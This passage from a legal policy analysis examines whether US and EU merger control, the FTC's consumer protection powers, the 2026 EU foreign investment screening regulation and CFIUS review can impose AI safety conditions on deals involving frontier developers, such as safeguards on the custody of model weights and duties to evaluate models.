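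In both cases a private party raised the wider good as a defence, whereas here the government would be raising it. That difference seems unlikely to help the government, because a judge who may not treat public safety as a reason to allow an anticompetitive merger can hardly treat it as a reason to block a merger that does not harm competition. The FTC took a similar view in 2007, when it cleared Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick despite complaints about privacy. It said it had no legal authority to require conditions unrelated to antitrust, and added that regulating the privacy practices of just one company could itself harm competition.

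### Safety as a kind of quality

Safety can be brought within the test as an aspect of product quality. Agencies and courts accept that a merger can harm customers by lowering quality as well as by raising prices. If developers compete to offer safer models, a merger between two of them could reduce the pressure on both to be careful, and the resulting loss of quality would count as harm to competition. The FTC considered whether the merger in the DoubleClick case would harm privacy in this way. It did not reject the theory, though it did not find the evidence to support it.

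The argument would work best if the merging developers competed on security. Suppose both sell models to banks, which choose partly on how well each model resists attempts to trick it into leaking account data. Sales records show that one developer lost contracts to the other for this reason, and board papers show that it then hired outside testers to catch up. No third developer meets the banks' standards. A memo about the merger lists cutting the second testing team as a saving. An agency with those documents would have a fairly ordinary section 7 case, based on the loss of competition over security.

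Few frontier deals would look like that. Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who are not customers, so a bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. Some customers would rather have a model that refuses fewer requests. The agency would find better evidence on the kinds of safety that customers already demand than on the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

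The theory also depends on who the buyer is. A chipmaker or an investment fund that bought a developer and scrapped its safety programme might do more damage than a rival buyer would. But customers would have as many developers to choose from as before, so competition would be no weaker. Section 7 covers harm from the loss of a competitor, not harm from a new owner's worse judgement.

Companies would also dispute the premise that competition makes models safer. Many people who worry about AI risk believe it makes them less safe. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial rivalry pushes developers towards a "race to the bottom" on safety, and quotes the charter in which OpenAI worries about a race that leaves no time for precautions. A defendant's lawyers could cite that charter in court.

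Even a sound theory of harm might fail for lack of proof. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) counts 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft initiated between January 2024 and June 2026. The agencies sued to block none of them, although their 2023 guidelines offered new theories that would have applied to many. Snyder's main explanation is that these theories predict harms that may appear only after closing, while courts want evidence that exists beforehand. A claim that the merged company will test its future models less thoroughly is the same kind of prediction. Snyder also considers other explanations, and the absence of lawsuits can't show which is correct.

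If an agency proved its case, the usual remedy would be to make the companies sell something so that customers had a second supplier again. With models, this could mean giving a copy of the weights to another company, which would be a concern for anyone worried about who holds them. Alternatively, the agency could require the merged company to maintain its previous standard of testing for a few years, until new rivals appeared. That condition could cover the products and the kind of safety on which the two companies had competed. It would be hard to justify extending it to models that the developer uses only internally, or to protection against foreign spies if no customer had asked for it.

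The companies might also propose the condition themselves. When the FTC sued in March 2025 to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, GTCR waited until late July to offer a partial sale. The FTC objected that it lacked time to examine the offer, but the judge considered the offer anyway, found it sufficient and let the deal go ahead. A developer facing a safety-as-quality case could offer the court a mild commitment, and the agency would have to argue that it was inadequate.

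### How far settlements have stretched

Both agencies have become more willing to settle, including on terms that govern a company's conduct. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) gives the example of Boeing's purchase of the parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, in which Boeing agreed to sell some operations and to keep supplying its rivals.

The settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks is closer to AI. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to block the deal, saying that it would combine two of the three largest suppliers of wireless networks for businesses. It settled in June, shortly before trial. HPE agreed to sell one of its own wireless businesses and to auction a source-code licence covering Juniper's AI software for managing networks. A merger condition can evidently cover a company's most valuable code,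 but this one was meant to give a competitor access to it. An agency that used the same condition in a deal between frontier developers would need to add security terms to the licence, or the remedy would make the model weights easier to steal.

The FTC's settlement with the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG), finalized in September 2025, is the more unusual of the two. The order bars Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, though individual advertisers can still decide where to spend their own money. The FTC based the order on a conventional concern, that a merger leaving fewer large agencies would make it easier for them to coordinate, and no court had to decide whether this concern justified the remedy. Supporters can fairly say that the order forbids only collusion, but the FTC chose to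 forbid a kind of collusion that its leadership objected to politically.

This shows an agency using a merger to pursue a social aim, but the method doesn't transfer very well to safety conditions. A theory about coordination leads naturally to a ban on agreements between companies, and in AI the agreements at risk would include promises between developers to hold back dangerous models. Such a theory also gives an agency little basis for ordering one company to do more testing.

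Critics of such settlements worry about who decides their aims. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the Justice Department had dismissed, alleged that well-connected lobbyists had secured the HPE settlement. The department denied this. Axios reported that intelligence officials had favoured the merger as a way to strengthen an American competitor to China's Huawei. Gail Slater, the head of the antitrust division, left in February 2026 amid reported friction with the rest of the administration. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, so having the FTC review mergers instead would not resolve the concern.

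An administration that could require a stronger safety framework as a condition of clearance could also require a weaker one, or ask a developer to drop its limits on military use. Defenders of using merger review for wider aims can answer that politics already affects it, and that open safety criteria would be better than private lobbying. That supports having Congress write such criteria into law, but it is a weak argument for letting officials improvise them under a competition statute. A company with billions of dollars depending on a closing date has a strong incentive to agree to what officials ask, and nobody else may have standing to object.

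### The WhatsApp letter

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, so it can use that law to address safety promises without relying on section 7. Its 2014 letter to Facebook and WhatsApp came from its consumer protection side and was not a condition of the merger, which the FTC allowed. The letter relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and on an existing FTC order against Facebook. WhatsApp had told users that it collected little data and would not use it for advertising. The letter said the companies needed users' affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data already collected. For data collected later, it only recommended letting users opt out.

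In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would begin sharing users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of some uses, which is weaker than asking for consent. Privacy groups complained to the FTC, but it brought no case over the change, which shows that an agency can easily send a warning letter and then not enforce it.

Published safety promises could come under section 5's ban on deception. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is specific enough to be false. A promise about how a developer guards its weights would be an even stronger basis for a case, because the FTC has sued many companies whose security was worse than they claimed. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered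 to customers, which is difficult when the risks fall on other people.

The letter's firmest language concerned data that WhatsApp's users had already handed over, and customers of an AI model have usually handed over nothing comparable. If a new owner openly announces that it will do less testing from next month, customers can leave, and the owner has deceived nobody. Section 5 is therefore useful mainly against a buyer that secretly abandons the seller's promises.

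If the FTC can prove deception, it can seek broader remedies than a merger agency could. Its privacy and security settlements commonly last 20 years and require regular assessments by an outside expert. A similar order could effectively require an AI developer to undergo regular evaluations, and the FTC could seek one without a pending deal.

### A merger meant to slow a race

Merger law could also stop a deal that would make AI safer. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Two leading developers might decide that the surest way to do this was to merge, pool their safety teams and release models more slowly. An antitrust agency would see a merger of close competitors who planned to reduce output. Under *Professional Engineers*, the developers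 could not defend the merger by arguing that competition was dangerous.

The merging companies could argue that the merger would improve quality by producing safer models, which customers want. Courts treat such claims as efficiencies and have been very reluctant to let them justify a merger that otherwise harms competition. An agency that had told one court that rivalry keeps models safe might also struggle to persuade another that two rivals should combine to improve safety.

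Felstead considers looser forms of cooperation, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. He argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers even from cooperation that is probably lawful. His proposals include official guidance and new legislation to protect such cooperation. Guidance may be coming, because the two agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how competitors may collaborate, but a full merger would need more protection than guidance. Even if the agencies chose not to sue, the HSR Act preserves their right to challenge the deal later, and state attorneys general could bring their own case.

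Congress has made an exception of this kind for banks but not for AI developers. Three years after *Philadelphia National Bank*, it passed a law allowing a bank merger that harms competition if the benefits to the "convenience and needs of the community" clearly outweigh the harm.

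## European Union merger control and the 2026 investment screening law

In the EU, the European Commission reviews large mergers for harm to competition, while national governments protect security and other public interests. Some of those governments have never screened foreign buyers. A law the EU passed in June 2026 requires all of them to do so from January 2028 when the target develops the most advanced AI. That law is a better basis for safety conditions than merger control, although it applies only to foreign buyers and suits conditions on the custody of model weights much better than conditions on testing.

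### Which mergers the Commission can review

Companies must notify the Commission of a merger when their turnover passes the thresholds in the EU Merger Regulation of 2004. The main test is met when the companies together have more than €5 billion in worldwide turnover and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. A second test lowers those figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million but adds minimum sales in at least three member states. Neither test applies if each of the companies earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

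These thresholds measure sales, whereas the American ones start from the value of the deal. A developer with a large European subscription business would meet them. A laboratory that had trained a powerful model but released nothing would have no turnover, and a buyer could pay €30 billion for it without notifying the Commission. A sale of weights alone is even less likely to require notification, because the Commission treats a purchase of assets as a merger only if the assets form a business with its own turnover, and the weights of an unreleased model have none.

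For a few years the Commission had a way around the thresholds. Article 22 of the regulation lets member states refer a smaller deal to the Commission if it affects trade between them and threatens to harm competition significantly in their territory. The Commission used to discourage referrals from states that could not review the deal under their own law, but in 2021 it began to invite them. It tested this policy on the purchase of Grail, an American company developing a blood test for early signs of cancer, by Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. The deal was worth more than $7 billion, but Grail had no sales in Europe. France and five other countries asked the Commission to step in, and the Commission feared that Illumina would cut off Grail's rivals from its machines. Illumina closed the deal without waiting for a decision. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, fined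 Illumina €432 million for closing early, and ordered it to give up Grail.

In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. A member state with its own merger law may not refer a deal to the Commission that it has no power to review itself. The Court reasoned that companies need to know in advance which authority will examine their deal, and that legislators should change the thresholds if they miss important deals. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the one imposing the fine.

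The judgment matters for AI laboratories because, like Grail, they can sell for a high price while having low sales. Soon after the judgment, seven member states withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with the AI company Inflection. Some member states can still call in small deals under their own law and then refer them to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among AI chips. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. National authorities can also investigate a completed takeover as an abuse of dominance if the buyer was already dominant, but by then the buyer has the target's model weights.

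### The competition test

The European Commission (2026) says it approves a merger unconditionally unless it expects the deal to significantly impede effective competition in the EU. If it does, the companies may offer remedies, and the Commission may prohibit the merger if they are inadequate. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95% without conditions.

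The companies propose remedies themselves, as commitments. The Commission can reject an offer or push for a better one, but it cannot impose its own terms. Accepted commitments are binding, and breaking one can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Merger Regulation's preamble calls for commitments that are proportionate to the competition problem and entirely eliminate it. A buyer's promise to keep testing for dangerous capabilities would therefore qualify as a remedy only if it solved a competition problem.

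The European Commission's new merger guidelines widen the range of problems it may consider. It adopted them in December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The April draft, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), lists things besides price on which companies may compete, including quality, innovation, privacy, sustainability and resilience. Resilience means the market's ability to keep serving customers and to withstand and recover from serious shocks, and one factor in it is the cybersecurity of critical digital infrastructure. EUbusiness reports that the adopted version recognises sustainability and resilience as important competitive factors.

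The draft's list does not include safety, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission's changing treatment of privacy suggests how a new concern might be added. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the Commission treated privacy as a matter for data protection law. Two years later, when Microsoft bought LinkedIn, the Commission accepted that professional networks compete partly on privacy. It could treat a loss of competition on the security of AI models in the same way.

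Existing regulation can also weaken the case for a condition. The European Commission wrote in *Intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024), a paper for the OECD, that data protection rules may be relevant because they prevent some harmful effects of combining data. The AI Act could be relevant in a similar way. If the law already requires a buyer to evaluate its models, the Commission has less reason to ask the buyer to promise to do so.

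The draft otherwise has much the same limits as American law. Privacy, resilience and other such factors count only "to the extent they are relevant for the competitive process". To object to a merger, the Commission must explain how the merger would weaken competitive pressure and so let companies raise prices or lower quality. As in the United States, regulators therefore could not object to an investment fund buying a developer and dismissing its safety team.

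Resilience covers security, but it may fill only part of the gap. It would fit a merger between two developers whose models run hospital and electricity systems across Europe, because a single flaw could disable both after the merger. It fits the theft of weights less well, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original running, so customers lose nothing at first.

Merging companies could use the same ideas in their own favour. The draft favours mergers that make companies more able and willing to invest in the security of critical infrastructure, or that speed up access to scarce talent. It also allows for collective benefits outside the market in question, so a merger meant to slow an AI race would get more consideration than in an American court. But the benefits must fully compensate the customers whom the merger harms, and the draft casts doubt on widely dispersed benefits, which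 clearly include a lower risk of catastrophe.

In *EC proposes wide-ranging reform of merger guidelines* (2026), lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb expected the draft guidelines to give the Commission more latitude on resilience and security of supply. In ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines*, Annika Stöhr and Oliver Budzinski object that the draft brings industrial, trade and security policy into competition law and leaves regulation open to capture by business. Their worry applies to AI safety too, because the Commission could more readily use its extra latitude to approve a European AI champion than to slow one down. The draft's "innovation shield" also favours approval, by giving deals involving start-ups a gentler path. Crowell & Moring's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* lists AI among the areas where the draft extends scrutiny, but that scrutiny concerns AI's effect on competition.

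### Google's promises about Fitbit data

The Commission came closest to a weight custody condition when Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. Fitbit held records of its users' heart rates, sleep and movement. The Commission feared that Google would use them to target ads more precisely, which would make its lead in online advertising harder to challenge. It cleared the deal in December 2020 after Google made several commitments.

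Google promised not to use health and wellness data from European users' Fitbit devices for advertising. It would use technical barriers to store that data separately from the data its advertising business uses. European users could also choose whether other Google services, such as Maps and YouTube, could use their health data. These promises last ten years, and the Commission can extend the advertising promise for up to ten more. Google had to have a monitoring trustee in place before closing the deal. The trustee has access to Google's records, staff, facilities and technical information, and may share its reports with Ireland's data protection regulator.

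Much of this arrangement would work for model weights. A buyer could keep them in a separate system, limit which teams may use them, and let a trustee with its own engineers check the access logs. The ten-year term is also long for AI, where a model can become outdated in months.

Google's promise, though, limited how it could use Fitbit data and did not require protection against theft or accidents. Google could keep the data, and could use it outside advertising if users agreed. The Commission accepted the promise because it removed an advantage over rival advertisers. In the same package, Google agreed to keep giving other companies' health apps access to Fitbit data, with users' consent, because those apps compete with its own. A competition authority may want to keep data from one part of a company while opening it to outsiders. With a frontier model, opening access could spread something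 that safety specialists would rather keep in few hands.

Australia's competition authority rejected a similar offer from Google the same month. It doubted that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce such long-term promises in a complex and fast-moving industry.

Competition law would support a custody condition more directly if a merger gave the buyer access to a rival's secrets. If a cloud company that stores one developer's weights bought a competing developer, it would have a commercial reason to look at weights it was only supposed to host. The European Commission's draft has a section on mergers that give companies access to commercially sensitive information, so the Commission could seek a commitment to keep the hosted weights away from the newly acquired team. That commitment would protect the hosted weights but not those of the developer that the cloud company bought.

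### What national governments may add

When the Commission reviews a merger, national authorities may not also review its effect on competition. However, Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets governments take measures to protect other legitimate interests. The article lists public security, media plurality and prudential rules, which keep banks and insurers solvent. A government that relies on any other interest must tell the Commission before acting, and the Commission has 25 working days to decide whether to recognise that interest. The Commission has accepted consumer protection and the supply of water, so a government could try to invoke AI safety.

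Public security would be the more natural ground for protecting model weights. The draft guidelines, following the EU courts, require a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Governments must support their claims with specific evidence and may not use security as a pretext for promoting the national economy. Conditions are easier to justify than a prohibition, which would help a government that only wanted to keep weights secure.

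Two other principles in the draft make safety conditions harder to defend. A measure aimed at a single merger is more likely to count as discrimination than a general rule that also affects it. And where EU law already protects an interest comprehensively, national governments normally cannot go further. The AI Act arguably provides such protection through its rules on testing general-purpose models, though it leaves national security to the member states. A national condition that required stricter tests to protect consumers would therefore be vulnerable to challenge, while one that restricted who could copy the weights on security grounds would be easier to defend.

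The Commission has found breaches of these rules in five cases since 1999. In 2022 it ruled against Hungary, which had blocked the Austrian insurer VIG from buying the Hungarian business of a Dutch rival, Aegon. Under the draft, buyers from other member states are presumed harmless, but governments have more freedom over those from outside the EU. The same security condition would therefore be easier to impose on an American buyer than on a French one.

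### What the screening law covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is separate from merger control and applies based on the buyer's nationality and the target's technology, not on turnover. Its 2019 predecessor helped governments share information about foreign investments but did not require them to screen any. From 17 January 2028, every member state must require foreign investors to obtain authorisation before completing investments in certain sensitive companies. The new rules do not apply to deals that have closed or are already under screening by that date.

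A foreign investor is one from outside the EU, so American, British and Chinese buyers count, as do their EU subsidiaries. The law can apply to an investor without control if it takes an effective part in the company's management, which according to the preamble can happen through board seats, contracts or leverage as a supplier. An investor with as much influence over a European developer as Microsoft had over OpenAI might therefore need authorisation. Someone who buys shares purely as a financial investment does not need it.

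Article 4(15) requires authorisation when the target "conducts research in or develops" AI technologies listed in Annex I. The annex also lists semiconductor and quantum technologies. Point (a) of the AI entry covers general-purpose models suitable for developing space or defence applications, and point (b) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines them. Both points also cover AI systems based on such models.

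The scope of point (b) therefore depends largely on the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵.

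The AI Act's computing threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its large model does not pose such risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities. Until the Commission designates such a model, a foreign company could buy a European developer that had reached frontier performance with unusually little computing, and point (b) might not apply. The Commission cannot amend Annex I on its own, but it can change the AI Act's threshold as technology improves. Because the annex refers to the AI Act's definition instead of a specific number, such a change should also alter the scope of screening.

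Read literally, the extension to systems based on these models is very broad. A start-up in Lisbon that builds a legal assistant on an American frontier model is developing an AI system based on a model with systemic risk. An American investor might therefore need authorisation before taking a significant stake in the start-up, even though it has no access to the model's weights. National authorities may well read the annex more narrowly, if only to avoid reviewing many harmless filings.

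The AI provision's wording may not cover a European company that only holds and runs a copy of a frontier model, because such a company does no research or development. A foreign investment in a data-centre operator that hosts the model's weights could still need authorisation, but only if the operator's government has classed the operator as critical digital infrastructure.

### Deals outside the law

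A purely European buyer needs no authorisation under the regulation, even if it plans to abandon the developer's safety framework after closing. According to the preamble, the risks in question come from influence outside the EU, such as pressure from a foreign government. This reasoning makes sense for espionage, but European buyers can be as careless with a dangerous model as foreign buyers.

Most internal restructurings are also exempt. If DeepMind had been based in Paris, Google could have merged it with Google Brain without authorisation, because the ultimate owners stayed the same. The exemption does not apply if the reorganisation adds a company from a new non-EU country to the chain of ownership because, according to the preamble, that country's law might force the company to share information with intelligence services.

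The law does not cover a developer with no EU subsidiary, however many Europeans use its models. An American developer's sales office in Dublin would probably not count as a company that researches or develops AI. Its research laboratory in Munich might count if it were set up as a German company, and a new foreign owner of the whole group could then need Germany's approval. Even then, German officials would have much more power over the laboratory than over model weights stored in Texas.

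A foreign buyer might be able to avoid screening under the regulation by buying only a model's weights. The regulation covers a foreign investment only if it gives the investor an effective part in managing or controlling the European company, which buying a copy of its model does not. Some countries screen asset purchases under their own laws, and the regulation allows national rules to go further than its own, but it does not clearly require governments to examine a sale of weights.

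The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is a rough model of a covered deal. A Canadian developer that bought a German one in 2029 would need Germany's approval if the German company's work fell within Annex I, but a French buyer would not.

### What authorities may consider and order

Security or public order is the only ground for intervening. The preamble requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, and its examples include risks to essential public services, military interests and "the survival of the population". Some dangers that safety frameworks address would meet that description, such as a model that helps make biological weapons or attack a power grid, but a model that gives biased advice about loans would not.

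Article 19 lists the factors authorities must consider. Several are relevant to the custody of model weights, including the availability of critical technologies and the protection of intellectual property and other intangible assets. The preamble gives algorithms and trade secrets as examples of such assets, and weights would be a natural addition. Authorities also consider whether the investor is likely to serve a foreign government's aims or strengthen a foreign military, whether it hides its owners, and whether it must share information with intelligence services without proper oversight.

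The list does not include the investor's record of testing models or keeping safety promises, though authorities may consider other relevant information. They would still have to connect that record to the deal, because conditions must address a risk that arises from the foreign investment. A plan to close the developer's testing team would be good evidence of such a risk. But if the developer had never tested its models properly, the purchase might not change the danger.

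If an authority finds a likely threat, it must either impose mitigating measures or prohibit the investment, and it may prohibit only if nothing else would be adequate. Unlike the Commission in merger control, it can write the conditions itself. Several of the measures listed in the regulation could support safety frameworks, although the list was not drafted for that purpose.

| Measure the law names | Possible use in an AI deal |
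|---|---|
| Changes to the company's governance | A safety committee whose members the buyer cannot dismiss alone |
| Changes to the investor's voting rights | No vote for the buyer on weakening the safety framework |
| Conditions on access to sensitive technology | Only named staff may copy or export the weights |
| Continuation of business activities | The evaluation team stays open and funded |
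| Cybersecurity protocols | A set standard of protection for every copy of the weights |
| Storing and processing specific data in the EU | The weights stay in European data centres, if they count as data |

The list is not exhaustive, so an authority could also order testing. But before deciding, it must consider whether other EU or national laws can deal with the problem. A buyer would argue that a second set of tests was disproportionate because the AI Act already requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. The authority could answer that a test for a particular military or intelligence threat goes beyond what the AI Act covers. It would find it harder to justify, on security grounds, a general duty to keep following the seller's safety framework, especially the parts about accidents unrelated to the buyer.

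Review before closing also helps most with custody conditions. Recital 27 of the preamble says that many risks arise as soon as the investor gains its role in the company, and that authorities cannot effectively mitigate them afterwards. It warns of "irreversible access to sensitive information, critical technologies, essential infrastructure or strategic assets". Model weights are an extreme case, since a new owner could copy them in an afternoon and authorities could not later prove, even with an order, that every copy was gone. An evaluation duty is less urgent, because officials who imposed one a month late would lose only a month of tests.

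If a buyer fails to file, the authority can examine the deal for at least 24 months after completion, impose penalties and order the buyer to unwind it. The threat might deter an established company with other business in Europe, but it would do little about model weights that had already been moved abroad.

### Each government decides for itself

The country where the target is established makes the decision. Its first review lasts up to 45 days, and a longer investigation may follow. Other governments can send comments, and the Commission can issue an opinion and propose conditions. The deciding government must give these "due consideration", meet the others if they ask, and explain any disagreement, but it does not have to follow their advice. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, A&O Shearman expects national differences to remain.

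For AI this is a weakness. A stolen or badly tested model can do harm anywhere in Europe, while the jobs and investment from a sale go mostly to the country that approves it. A government eager for an American company to build a research centre may not want to attach conditions to the deal that mainly protect its neighbours.

The other governments may not hear about the deal in time. The host government must notify them if a foreign state controls the buyer, or if the buyer is under EU sanctions or has seriously broken earlier conditions. It must also notify them if the authority opens an in-depth investigation and the target has subsidiaries elsewhere in the EU or takes part in certain EU programmes, including the Horizon Europe research fund. A private American company with a clean record could therefore buy a developer that operates in only one country and get approval in the first 45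 days without any compulsory notification. The host government should still notify the others if it thinks the deal could threaten their security, but it alone decides whether that is the case. Other governments and the Commission can send comments for up to 15 months after completion, but the host government may still decline to act.

Each authority must publish contact details through which companies, trade unions and civil society groups can submit information in confidence, so a developer's worried employees could report a plan to move a model's weights or close the testing team. They might never learn how the authority responded, because the annual reports that governments must publish give only aggregated and anonymised figures.

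## CFIUS review of foreign buyers in the United States

The United States has had a law for blocking foreign takeovers on security grounds since 1988. The year before, the Japanese company Fujitsu dropped its plan to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor after fierce opposition in Washington, even though Fairchild already had a French owner. Abdelhady recounts in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* that opponents complained that the government had no legal authority to stop the deal. Congress granted that authority in section 721 of the Defense Production Act. CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, dates from 1975 and now works under that section.

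Section 721 gives officials a strong basis for controlling who gets a developer's model weights when the buyer is foreign. It is a weaker basis for requiring that buyer to test its models, and weaker still for requiring it to keep the seller's general safety promises.

### How a case proceeds

The committee's members are the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. Because the Commerce Department houses the government's centre for testing AI models, the committee could get advice on a frontier model more easily than an antitrust agency could. In 2025 the Treasury also set up a branch of scientists and engineers to examine foreign investments.

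Companies can file a short declaration instead of a full notice, and CFIUS must respond to it within 30 days. In 2025, CFIUS cleared 67% of deals within those 30 days or the first 45-day review, not counting days when the government had no funding. Those funding gaps paused the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total.

Delay gives the committee leverage. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed in 2025, usually because officials had told them the deal posed a security risk and the companies wanted more time to consider the proposed conditions. They filed again in 51 of those cases and abandoned the deal in seven, either because the committee could find no conditions that would resolve the risk or because the companies refused the ones it proposed.

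If conditions cannot resolve the risk, the committee can send the deal to the President, who must announce the decision publicly. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security, and must judge that other laws do not give adequate authority to address the threat. Courts may not review those findings, but they can hear some constitutional claims. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farms near a Navy training area in Oregon was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Takiguchi (2026) cites research showing that judges constrain presidents much less than they constrain agencies. A buyer can challenge the committee's own actions in court, but few would do so over a safety condition while the President could still block the deal.

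CFIUS imposes conditions on few of the deals it reviews. The committee handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 the year before, and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the rise entirely to declarations. CFIUS cleared 15 deals with mitigation agreements, about 7% of the 207 notices, and the President prohibited two. At the end of the year CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, including those from earlier years. The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 234 covers a frontier model.

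### Control, smaller stakes and compulsory filing

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. There is no minimum price. In January 2026, President Trump ordered a company called HieFo, which he said a Chinese citizen controlled, to give up chip-making assets it had bought in 2024 for about $3 million.

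A 2018 reform extended CFIUS review to smaller investments in certain sensitive businesses, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) describes as those involving critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. These investments are covered only if the investor gets more than shares, such as a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology or data. Frontier developers have raised much of their money by selling minority stakes, so this extension matters to them more than the rules on takeovers do.

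Companies must file with CFIUS when a foreign government has a large interest in the investor and the investor is buying at least a quarter of the votes in a sensitive business. They must also file when the target business makes a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from compulsory filing and from the rules on smaller stakes, but CFIUS can still review them when they take control.

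CFIUS can also call in a deal that nobody filed, at any time, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 it investigated 90 such deals, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. The threat of a late review may persuade a careful buyer to file early. As in the EU, though, a late review does little about model weights that are already abroad.

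### Are model weights a critical technology?

Frontier model weights have not counted as a critical technology in their own right since 19 November 2026, though they arguably did for the 22 months before that.

The CFIUS regulations define critical technologies using lists established under other laws, mostly for export control. An item on the Commerce Department's control list qualifies if the department controls it for certain reasons, such as "regional stability". A technology on none of these lists does not qualify, even if it is dangerous.

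In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The bureau based the licence requirement on regional stability, which brought the weights within the CFIUS definition of critical technologies. A company that developed such a model would then have been a sensitive business, and many foreign investors would have had to file with CFIUS before taking even a small stake that came with a board seat.

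In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not remove the entry from the list. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

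The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed entry 4E091. The Bureau's document also tightened controls on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, on the grounds that those companies could use it to train models for weapons development or cyber-espionage. The United States now restricts the chips needed to make such a model more tightly than the finished weights, although exports of weights to sanctioned countries and blacklisted companies can still need a licence.

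The CFIUS definition depends on whether an item is on the list, regardless of enforcement. On a literal reading, a foreign investor who took a board seat at a frontier developer in the 22 months between the rule and its repeal may therefore have had a duty to file.

A developer can still be a sensitive business for other reasons. It may design its own advanced chips or build models for weapons systems. It may also qualify because of its users' data, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and a company that holds identifiable health data on more than a million people generally counts. Qualifying through data would let CFIUS review a minority stake in most large chatbot companies, but it would make filing compulsory only if a foreign government backed the investor.

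CFIUS probably cannot review a sale of only a copy of the weights. The buyer must acquire an interest in an American business, and assets do not always amount to one. In an example from the regulations, CFIUS cannot review a foreign company's purchase of a warehouse if the company gets only the empty building, but it can if the company also takes the staff, customer list, equipment and software that make the warehouse a going concern. Weights sold without staff or customers look more like the empty building, even though they may be the developer's most valuable asset. Export control was the natural way to cover such a sale, but the November rule removed the entry written for it.

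The table assumes a developer that trains closed models, has millions of users and owns no other export-controlled technology.

| Deal | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the companies file? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company buys the developer | Yes | No, unless a foreign government has a large interest in the buyer |
| Foreign company takes 5% and a board seat | Probably, because of the users' data | No |
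| Foreign fund takes 5% with no special rights | No | No |
| Foreign government's fund takes 30% of the votes | Yes, if the users' data makes the developer a sensitive business, or if the stake gives control | Yes, if the developer is a sensitive business |
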